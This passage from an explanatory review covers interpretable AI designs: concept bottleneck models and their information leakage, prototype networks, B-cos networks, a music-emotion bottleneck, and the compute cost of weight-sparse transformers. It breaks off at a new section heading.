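On some image and sound tasks, networks that predict named concepts, or compare parts of a picture with learned examples, come within a few percentage points of similar black boxes, and a few match or beat them. But these designs are only partly interpretable, because a large network that nobody can read still turns the pixels or sound into concepts, and people can follow only the last step. Recent audits suggest that much of the accuracy comes from information the named concepts do not express.

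### Why pixels and sound waves are harder than tables

Unlike a column in a loan table, a pixel means nothing by itself. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Pointing the camera slightly to the left would change most of them, even though the picture would show the same bird. A rule such as "if number 40,000 is above 0.5, answer 'sparrow'" would therefore be easy to read but useless. Sound has the same problem. A recording may have 22,050 measurements per second, and nobody could judge from any one of them whether the music is sad.

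An interpretable image model therefore has to turn pixels into features that a person can name, such as a curved beak. Hand-designed features worked poorly, so newer models let a network learn the features and then restrict how it can use them.

### Predicting a bird from its beak and wings

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the prediction into two steps:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

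Here *x* is the image, *g* is a large network that scores each named concept, and *f* is a smaller model that computes an answer from those scores alone. Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models.

Suppose a photograph shows a red-winged blackbird, but the red patch on its wing is in shadow. The network *g* gives "pointed beak" a score of 0.9, "black body" 0.9 and "red wing patch" only 0.1. In this example, for each species, *f* multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. A birdwatcher then notices the patch and changes its score to 1.

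| Term | Red-winged blackbird | Brewer's blackbird | Red-winged, after correction | Brewer's, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Pointed beak | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Black body | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Red wing patch | +0.4 | −0.3 | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| **Total** | **1.1** | **2.4** | **4.7** | **−0.3** |

The model first predicts "Brewer's blackbird" and changes its prediction after the correction. The birdwatcher only had to recognise a red patch, which is easier than knowing the species.

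Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and on knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. They trained the two steps in three ways. An independent bottleneck trains *f* on the true concepts, and a sequential one trains *f* on the scores that *g* produces. A joint bottleneck trains both steps together and minimises

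error in the answer + *λ* × error in the concepts

A small *λ* lets the network distort the concepts to improve the answer. For the X-rays, the table gives the typical error in grades, which run from 0 to 3.

| Model (2020) | Birds: accuracy | Knees: typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 0.418 |
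| Black box | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Black box that also learns to predict the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |

These networks are old, but the pattern is still informative. On birds, the gap was 2.4 points for the joint bottleneck and more than 6 for the others. On knees, the bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary black box. The black box in the last row is a fairer comparison because it also learned from the concept labels. Against that model, the gap on birds widens to 3.7 points, and the difference on knees is too small to distinguish from chance.

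The knee task suits a bottleneck because doctors assign the grade using much the same concepts as the model. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as the black box trained on all of them. No one defines a bird species by the 112 attributes used in the bird task, so even a complete and accurate list of them may leave the species uncertain.

Correcting concepts helped on both tasks. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with their true values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They took these values from the dataset, so corrections from a doctor who sometimes misreads an X-ray would help less. The independent bottleneck, which had learned from true concepts, benefited most.

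The bottlenecks also relied less on the background. In one test, each species appeared against its own type of background during training, and the researchers shuffled the backgrounds afterwards. The black box's accuracy fell to 37%, while the joint bottleneck reached 52%.

Labelling the concepts takes a lot of work. The bird dataset originally had 312 attributes labelled for each photograph, which required about 3.7 million judgements. Different people looked at different photographs, so their mistakes went unchecked. Koh and colleagues reduced these mistakes by majority vote, so if most photographs of crows were labelled "black wings", every crow got that label.

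### Information that leaks through the scores

Leakage means a bottleneck's scores carry information about the answer that the concepts' names do not express. For example, a network might give "curved beak" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. A person would read both as "yes", but *f* can learn to tell the species apart by the difference.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the concepts people had recorded for each bird photograph, without the photographs themselves. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while a joint concept bottleneck in the same audit reached 72.6%. The limit for concepts alone may be higher than 37.5%, since the labels contain errors and a network can detect degrees of a concept that a yes-or-no label leaves out, but the gap to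 72.6% is still large.

Majority voting is one way the extra information can enter. The voted labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time because, for example, a bird's legs are out of view or males and females look different. Yet the bottleneck matched about 95% of the voted labels, which a network using only what is visible could not do. A network can reach that figure by identifying the species and outputting that species' list of concepts, without detecting the beak.

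To find out where the information enters, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each concept score could use. They then trained a simple classifier to name the species from the scores alone.

| Part of the picture behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of it | 95.8% | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
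| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With the 33-pixel patches, the scores held roughly as much information as the human labels, but this fix lowered species accuracy by 29 points. The researchers caution that changing the network may have affected more than patch size. Small patches also can't show some genuine concepts, such as body shape.

Even with the patches, the network did not always use the right part of the image. Under the voted labels, its scores peaked near the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% of the time for body concepts. It often used the head, which identifies the species well, to predict the colour of a wing or tail. Training on labels for individual photographs changed these figures to 59% and 46%, but it also cut the accuracy of species predictions made from the scores to 25%.

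If the "red wing patch" score has come to indicate whether a bird has the head of a red-winged blackbird, the birdwatcher who corrects that score unintentionally changes the information *f* uses about the head.

Some designs gain accuracy by using information that the visible scores don't show. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score. In the audit, one of them reached 76.9% accuracy, but a classifier that used only its visible scores reached 69.7%. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept described changed the predicted species 19.4% of the time but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the new prediction.

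Saralajew and colleagues accept some leakage. When a list of concepts is incomplete, an accurate model may need extra information, but developers should not credit the concepts with the accuracy that information adds.

### Concepts from vision-language models

Developers can now avoid most of the labelling. A language model generates phrases that describe each class, such as "long tail". A vision-language model, which converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, then scores how well each phrase matches an image.

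*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared concept bottleneck models with linear probes. A linear probe classifies images using weighted sums of the output of an image encoder, a large network trained in advance. Both used the same encoder, so the difference shows how much the concept step reduces performance. For ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the table gives the best result from four vision-language models.

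| Dataset and image encoder | Bottleneck | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, ResNet-50 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 1.2 points |
| ImageNet100, DINOv2 | 92.2% | 92.7% | 0.5 points |
| ImageNet100, Franca | 93.7% | 94.1% | 0.4 points |
| ImageNet100, Perception Encoder | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 points |
| Places365, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 points |

Better encoders raised the accuracy of both models and narrowed the gap on ImageNet100. The gap also depended on the vision-language model. With ResNet-50 and SAIL, it was almost 6 points instead of 1.2. The gap was much larger on Places365, a set of scenes in 365 categories, perhaps because a list of short phrases describes a scene less completely than an object. A bottleneck with a newer encoder reached 54.6% there, which beats the old black box, but a black box with the newer encoder might do better.

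High accuracy does not show that such a model uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced the phrases with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Bottlenecks of a common design still scored over 85% on ImageNet100. A little algebra explains why. If *h* is the encoder's output, and both steps are weighted sums with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, then

answer scores = *W*₂(*W*₁*h*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*h*

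The two steps merge into one weighted sum of the encoder's output, which is a linear probe regardless of what the concepts are named.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier can recover a black box's exact answer from meaningless concepts if there are enough of them. For example, if an encoder outputs 2,000 numbers that vary in only 100 independent directions, 100 random weighted sums will usually be enough to reconstruct all 2,000. The proof assumes that the directions combine linearly, which may be only approximately true of real encoders. The result suggests that a longer list of concepts can carry more information that the concepts' names don't describe.

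Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the part of the model that computes the concepts, so that the weighted sums can no longer merge. Using meaningless concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. The model was probably still right more than half the time, compared with 1% for guessing, so the added step reduces the problem but does not remove it. The step also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts. With ResNet-50 and SAIL, the bottleneck reached 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for the probe. Training the bottleneck to imitate the probe's scores raised its accuracy to 85.5%. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that imitation could bring back leakage, but they did not test for it.

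Automatic labels can also contain systematic errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that random errors can cancel out over many pictures, but if a vision-language model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the bottleneck will learn to confuse them. They propose measuring such errors directly, because accuracy on the final task does not reveal them.

*AnyBottle* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result, matching or beating a black-box teacher on six image datasets without human concept labels. It used far fewer concepts than earlier methods of this type, and on three of the datasets, 27 or fewer were enough to reach 90% of its full accuracy. A short list of concepts is easier to read and should leave less room for leakage. But easy datasets with few categories need few concepts, and the teacher was weak on ISIC-7, a set of skin lesions, so matching it there is weaker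 evidence.

### Comparing parts of a picture with stored examples

A birdwatcher may also say that a bird's head looks like the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, without naming any concept. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built this kind of comparison into a network called ProtoPNet, which needs only the species labels. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each square with a list of numbers.
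2. The model holds ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the list for a piece of a real training photograph.
3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest square in the new photograph. If *d* is the distance between the two lists and *ε* is a tiny constant, the similarity is log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)), which is highest when the lists are identical.
4. The model multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each species.

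In one example, a bird's head had a similarity of 3.954 to a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With those weights, the two comparisons contribute 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the clay-coloured sparrow's score and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to the Brewer's sparrow's score.

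Chen, Li and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet's accuracy was comparable to that of the same network without prototypes. But *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) found that ProtoPNet's published code let accuracy on the test pictures influence training, and that its successors also had no separate data for tuning. The accuracy figures for ProtoPNet and its successors may therefore be too high.

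Those older figures also suggest that accuracy rises with the number of prototypes. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), whose prototypes can adjust to a bird's pose, reached 81.5% on the birds with one prototype per species, 86.1% with six, and 86.4% with ten. The last figure is almost the same as the 86.5% of MA-CNN, a network that focuses on parts of the picture but has no prototypes. But with 200 species, six prototypes each make 1,200 to inspect, and ten each make 2,000.

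The main objection is that two patches can look alike to the network but not to people. The network compares lists of numbers, and nothing in step 3 ensures that patches with similar numbers look similar. *Deformable ProtoPNet* reports such mismatches in its own results. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) compares prototype networks by purity, a score up to 1 for how consistently a prototype matches the same part of the bird. ProtoPool had the highest accuracy of four older designs, at 85.5%, but a purity of only 0.35. The original ProtoPNet had a lower accuracy, 79.2%, but a higher purity, 0.44.

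People can repair some of these prototypes by hand. In *Personalized Interpretability*, one prototype represented both a bird's head and its wing, so the method split it into two. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without lowering the network's accuracy. But someone has to spend time looking for the mixed prototypes.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies ProtoPNet's training, which alternates between three stages and has extra penalties to keep the prototypes apart. OPAL gives each class a fixed set of slots and makes all the slots compete for each region of the picture. Carretero and colleagues report that it was consistently more accurate than the same networks without the interpretable layer on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. If other teams confirm this, the interpretable layer does not reduce accuracy on such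 tasks. However, OPAL's slots are fixed directions instead of pieces of real photographs, so users can see which regions of a picture supported the answer but have no stored example to compare them with.

### Networks that summarise themselves

B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, use neither concepts nor prototypes. They change the calculation inside each unit so that the whole network reduces to one weighted sum for any given picture. A B-cos unit takes the usual weighted sum of its inputs *x*, using weights *w* with a total length of 1, and multiplies it by a measure of how closely the inputs line up with the weights:

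output = |cos(*x*, *w*)|^(*B* − 1) × (*w* · *x*)

For a given picture, the cosine is a fixed number, so each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. As in the concept bottlenecks, these sums combine into a single weighted sum, which gives the exact contribution of every pixel. The resulting map is the network's own calculation, whereas some saliency maps barely changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights. When *B* is above 1, a unit responds strongly only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards recognisable patterns. Böhle and colleagues reported accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks on the ImageNet photographs.

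The summary is faithful, but only for one picture. For example, suppose a unit has *B* = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 1.8. The second input contributes nothing because its weight is zero. But setting that input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. As with Shapley values, people can't use a correct division of the output to predict what would happen if the input changed. The map also shows where the evidence is without identifying what it is.

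### Emotion in music

The same designs work for sound. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) studies a concept bottleneck that rates film music on eight qualities, such as sadness and tension. The model first predicts seven concepts that musicians use, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, then computes each rating as a weighted sum of them. The paper compares it with two black boxes, one of which has the same structure but no concept labels.

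On ordinary recordings, the interpretable model's average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for the black boxes. Its ratings correlated somewhat less strongly with those of human experts, at 0.67 compared with 0.73 and 0.70.

Hoedt and colleagues then tested the models with an adversarial attack, which slightly changes a recording in whatever way most increases a model's error. The interpretable model lost much less accuracy than either black box. It was about as robust as black boxes trained on attacked recordings, without the extra computing that such training requires. That training also lowered the black boxes' correlation on ordinary recordings to 0.67 and 0.66, a loss similar to the interpretable model's.

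Hoedt and colleagues stress that they tested only one interpretable model on one task. That model also had more training data. The black boxes trained only on film music, from a collection of 360 excerpts, while the interpretable model also used musicians' ratings of 5,000 snippets. Its robustness may come from the additional music as much as from the concepts. Training a black box on the same snippets would help separate the two effects.

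## Why do weight-sparse language models need so much more compute?

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks still rely on a large, uninterpretable network for most of their computation. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make a language model's internal computation interpretable too, by training the model with nearly all its weights set to zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Much of that compute probably goes to multiplying by zero, because current chips and training methods process zero weights like any others.

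### Why dense networks are hard to read

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is called a channel. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, and MLP layers process each token separately with units called neurons. In a dense model, a neuron connects to thousands of others and usually responds to several unrelated things.

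One likely reason is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if "bird" sets them to (1, 0), "loan" to (−0.5, 0.87) and "music" to (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the neurons' values by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the results. When "bird" is present, the result is 1 for "bird" and about −0.5 for the other two, and the network can ignore negative results. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but a person who sees −0.5 on the first neuron cannot tell whether it means "loan" or "music".

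This packing also makes connections misleading. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, describes the resulting side effects as "interference weights". Two parts of a model can be connected by a large weight even though they never work together on real text, so a reader may infer a function that doesn't exist.

Arora, Wu and colleagues challenge the view that ordinary neurons are so hard to use. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that describing a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. This weakens the case for translating neurons into other units first, but a neuron can help trace a behaviour and still have several meanings.

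### Training with almost all the weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on Python code. Most had eight layers and 2,048 channels. Training repeats two steps:

1. An ordinary training step adjusts every weight, including those at zero.
2. In each table of weights, the program keeps the largest values, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero.

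If a row holds 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and the training program keeps two weights, it keeps 0.9 and −1.2, the two furthest from zero, and sets the others to zero. A weight at zero can return only if a single update moves it further from zero than the smallest weight kept. The program starts with all the weights and usually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

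In a weight-sparse model, each neuron has so few connections that it is hard to spread a concept over many channels. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that the big advantage of removing weights is being certain that the parts interact sparsely, with no interference weights. He calls the compute needed for training a "terrible cost".

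### Finding the circuit for a task

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the parts of the model that each perform one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. In others, it decides whether a variable holds text or a set, or whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

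A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a small circuit, the researchers gave each node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the program freezes the node at its average value on ordinary code, so it no longer carries information about the case at hand. Training then adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to reduce

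error on the task + *c* × number of nodes kept

where *c* sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on Python code. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task in the sparse model, performance on that task fell sharply.

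### How the model closes a string

Python accepts text in single or double quotes, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, Gao and colleagues found one neuron that detects an opening double quote and another that detects a single quote.
2. These neurons write to two channels. The "quote detector" is positive for either mark, while the "quote type" is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
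3. A later attention layer compares a number from the current token, called the query, with a number from each earlier token, called the key. The query here is practically constant and the key is the quote detector, so nearly all the attention goes to the opening quote.
4. The layer copies the quote type from there to the current token. A positive number makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative number a single one.

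Suppose the string began with a double quote and ten other tokens are in view. With invented values, the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and the others have 0. Attention turns each score *s* into a share proportional to *eˢ*:

| Token | Attention score | Share of attention | Quote type | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 6 | 97.6% | +1 | +0.976 |
| Each of the ten others | 0 | 0.24% | 0 | 0 |

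The total is +0.976, so the model closes the string with a double quote. With a single quote at the start, the total would be −0.976.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges in the whole model, nine of which are used to close the string. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues hope that people could find such a circuit by reading the model, without first choosing a task.

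The researchers used a second circuit, for nested lists, to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. The researchers also predicted from the circuit that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would cause a mistake, and it did.

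The nested-list circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217 edges. They only partly understood a third circuit, which handles variable types. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen these three circuits because they looked simple.

### Do the circuits show what the model does?

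Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. On two of three tasks, every sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only some did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori also showed that the search can find a circuit the model doesn't use. In one test, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a rule that makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

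In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. During the search, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. When both names were male or both were female, many of these circuits were almost always wrong, but the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. Those circuits must have used the shortcut, while the full model did not.

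Drori set disabled nodes to zero instead of to their average, which made circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful, so the faults may be less common in the original circuits. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted how the full model would handle long lists in new inputs, which is good evidence for their bracket circuit and stronger evidence than circuit size alone.

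In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined weights in the MLP layers one at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for where that weight matters, such as "after verbs of speech". They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

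| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a public dense model | 0.4% |

The second and third models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a simple description, but about 90% of the sparse model's remaining weights still failed the test.

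### What a chip does with the zeros

A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has 4,194,304 weights. If one in 1,000 is nonzero, that leaves about 4,194, or about two per row. At two operations per weight, the nonzero weights need about 8,400 operations per token, while the full matrix needs about 8.4 million.

Chips are much faster at working with full tables of numbers than with sparse ones, so having fewer nonzero weights doesn't necessarily reduce the compute a model needs. Gao and colleagues report that the Tensor Cores on Nvidia's H100, which are circuits built for multiplying tables of numbers, can do about 989 trillion operations per second. The rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

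Tensor Cores are fast because they process whole tiles of neighbouring numbers, up to 128 by 256, and reuse each number many times. The 2,048 by 2,048 table divides into 128 such tiles. If the nonzero weights are scattered evenly, about 33 of the 32,768 numbers in each tile are nonzero. Practically no tiles are empty and can be skipped, so the Tensor Cores have to process every zero.

For comparison, a dense table with about the same number of nonzero weights is only 65 by 65. The times below apply only if the chip runs at full speed on many tokens together.

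| Table and method | Operations per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, all weights on Tensor Cores | 8.4 million | 8.5 nanoseconds |
| Sparse, only nonzero weights on the other cores | 8,400 | 0.14 nanoseconds |
| Dense, 65 by 65, on Tensor Cores | 8,450 | 0.0085 nanoseconds |

Processing the zeros makes the sparse table 1,000 times slower than the small dense one. Skipping them would reduce the difference to about 16 times. This comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't account for all the extra compute, because a dense model of equal capability may not have the same number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues give only the overall range of 100 to 1,000 times.

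Skipping zeros also saves less time in practice than in theory. Based on the two speeds, it should save time whenever fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it did so only below 1%, which suggests that the slower cores reached roughly a sixth of their nominal speed. The calculation above ignores the time it takes to fetch scattered numbers from memory.

Nvidia's chips have a mode for tables in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This mode can at most double the speed, and the researchers usually gained less. A table with one nonzero weight in 1,000 has far more zeros than the mode can use.

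### Why training saves even less

Training involves three large multiplications for each table of weights:

- computing the layer's output from its input
- passing the error back to the layer before
- working out how to adjust each weight

Of the three multiplications needed to train a layer, the first two use the sparse weights, so a program could skip the zeros. The third multiplies the layer's inputs by the errors, both of which Gao and colleagues treat as dense. For a 2,048 by 2,048 table of weights, the three take about 25.2 million operations per token. Even if the first two took no time, the third would still need 8.4 million, so training could become at most three times faster.

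Only 4,194 of the resulting adjustments will matter, but the program can't identify them until it has compared all the adjusted weights. Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to estimate which adjustments will matter or to compare the weights less often.

The optimiser, which turns errors into adjustments, adds to the problem. The researchers used Adam, which stores two running averages for every weight. For this table, that is 8.4 million numbers, compared with about 8,400 if Adam stored averages only for nonzero weights. When the researchers kept only the most important averages, the models learned noticeably less well.

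They also found it helpful to start with a dense model and remove weights gradually, which leaves few zeros to skip early on. They did not use their faster sparse programs in training because adapting the rest of the code would have slowed their experiments.

### How much could better hardware help?

Gao and colleagues think part of the penalty is unavoidable. In a sparse table, any input may connect to any output, so a chip needs wiring that can carry each weight from memory to the right arithmetic circuit. This wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic circuits. They conclude that even a chip designed for sparse models could never do as many operations as a dense chip of the same area.

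This is a convincing reason to expect some lasting penalty for scattered weights, but it doesn't mean the penalty has to be 100-fold or 1,000-fold. The two kinds of core on the H100 differ 16-fold because Nvidia chose to devote much of the chip to dense multiplication. The difference would be smaller on a chip with more room for sparse work.

Arranging the nonzero weights in solid blocks would avoid the wiring problem, since Tensor Cores could process the full tiles and skip the empty ones. But a full tile connects up to 128 inputs to 256 outputs, which recreates the dense connections that make a network hard to interpret.

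Other parts of the penalty come from training rather than from chips. Many neurons "die" during training, meaning they stop contributing but still use compute. The method probably also tries too few choices of which weights to keep. Gao and colleagues expect better training methods to help with both problems. They are also interested in sparse versions of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token.

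The number of nonzero weights a sparse model needs to match a dense one does not depend on the chip. If that number is close to the dense model's weight count, most of the compute penalty comes from hardware and software, but a large penalty would remain even on an ideal chip if the sparse model needs many more.

### Sparser weights, wider models

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicts Python code and interpretability by the average number of edges in its circuits. At a fixed total model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

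Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both performance and interpretability. A wider model has more possible places for each connection, and each neuron has fewer connections. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals from about 10 million to 1 billion. The weights added by widening are all zeros, but present hardware still processes them, so a wider model requires more compute.

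Training on more text did not have the same effect. It improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still lists this limit and the extra compute as unsolved problems. Most circuits were also much larger than the one for closing strings, averaging hundreds or thousands of edges. More capable models may need circuits too large for a person to check, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some complex behaviour may have no simple description.

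### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Because of the cost, Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train the most capable models this way. One alternative is to keep the dense model and train a sparse model to match its calculations. They connect the two with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. Training has three aims besides predicting text:

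- Each bridge should translate the activations accurately in both directions.
- If the dense model does the first layers and the sparse model finishes, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should be true if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

In one test, a sparse model and a dense model, each with four layers, read a string that began with a double quote. The researchers changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel to the value it would have for a single quote, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

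The dense model can then make the predictions, which avoids the extra compute at inference but still requires training the sparse model. The explanation is also post hoc, so its faithfulness depends on how well the bridges translate between the two models. Two tests with hand-picked channels provide only preliminary evidence.

To reduce the compute needed for training, Gao and colleagues suggest using the sparse model only for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests. They also want to study fully interpretable models of moderate size. In a forum summary of the paper (2025), Gao describes the main hope as a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which might reveal patterns that larger models share.

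Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the sparse model altogether. They take a table of weights *W* from a finished dense model and look for two sparse tables, *A* and *B*, whose product is close to it:

*W* ≈ *AB*

The units between *A* and *B* each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs, so researchers can trace circuits through them. To find *A* and *B*, researchers limit the number of nonzero weights and try to reproduce the layer's output on sample text. This search needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used to train their replacements, and its circuits had fewer connections than theirs.

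Yan and colleagues replaced only one table in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. In the smallest GPT-2, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP tables. The small errors can add up across that many tables, so they trained the remaining weights further to compensate. It is too early to say whether the method can make a whole large model readable.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Other researchers leave the weights dense and limit how many features or neurons can be active at once. Mack, Tou and colleagues estimate that their ParityTransformer needs 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar capability (*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, 2026).

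Before each MLP layer, the ParityTransformer converts its activations into a few active features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, but the MLP layer receives only those features, so nothing can bypass them. Fetching a large dictionary of features from memory would be slow, so the model calculates each feature's vector from its position in the dictionary, using simple operations that suit the chip.

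The extra compute comes mainly from slower learning, which means sparse models need more training text. A sparse model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 6.7 times as much text as a dense one and took 1.22 times as long per token, so training took 8.2 times as long in total. A sparse model with about 200 million parameters needed 9.4 times as much text and took 1.47 times as long per token, or 13.8 times as long in total. The upper end of the estimate therefore seems to come from the smaller model. This is a hopeful sign for larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

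This approach needs less compute, but the attention layers and the calculations inside each MLP layer are still dense, so people can read what goes into an MLP layer but not every step that follows. Automatically written descriptions of its features were also less accurate (0.80) than those for sparse autoencoders (0.86 and 0.89).

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit the neurons themselves. They trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the MLP layers (*M*) and the number of neurons that can be active at once (*K*). The loss roughly followed

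loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

By this formula, a sparse model with 8 active neurons per layer needs MLP layers only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. The difference is larger when the comparison is with a dense model. Their main model, with 8 of its 8,192 neurons active in each layer, needed eight times the width of a dense model with 1,024 neurons to match its loss. The chip still has to calculate all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, although it can skip the rest when it computes the layer's output. Counted in multiplications, the sparse model's MLP layers therefore need about four times as much compute as the dense model's.

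The neurons were much easier to describe than the dense model's. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time about which passages activated it, compared with 61% for the dense model's neurons and 50% for guessing. But the models had only five layers and a small child's vocabulary, so a general-purpose model could need a quite different amount of extra width. Developers of language models built around named concepts report a smaller overhead at a much larger scale.

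## Can a language model be built around named concepts at low cost?

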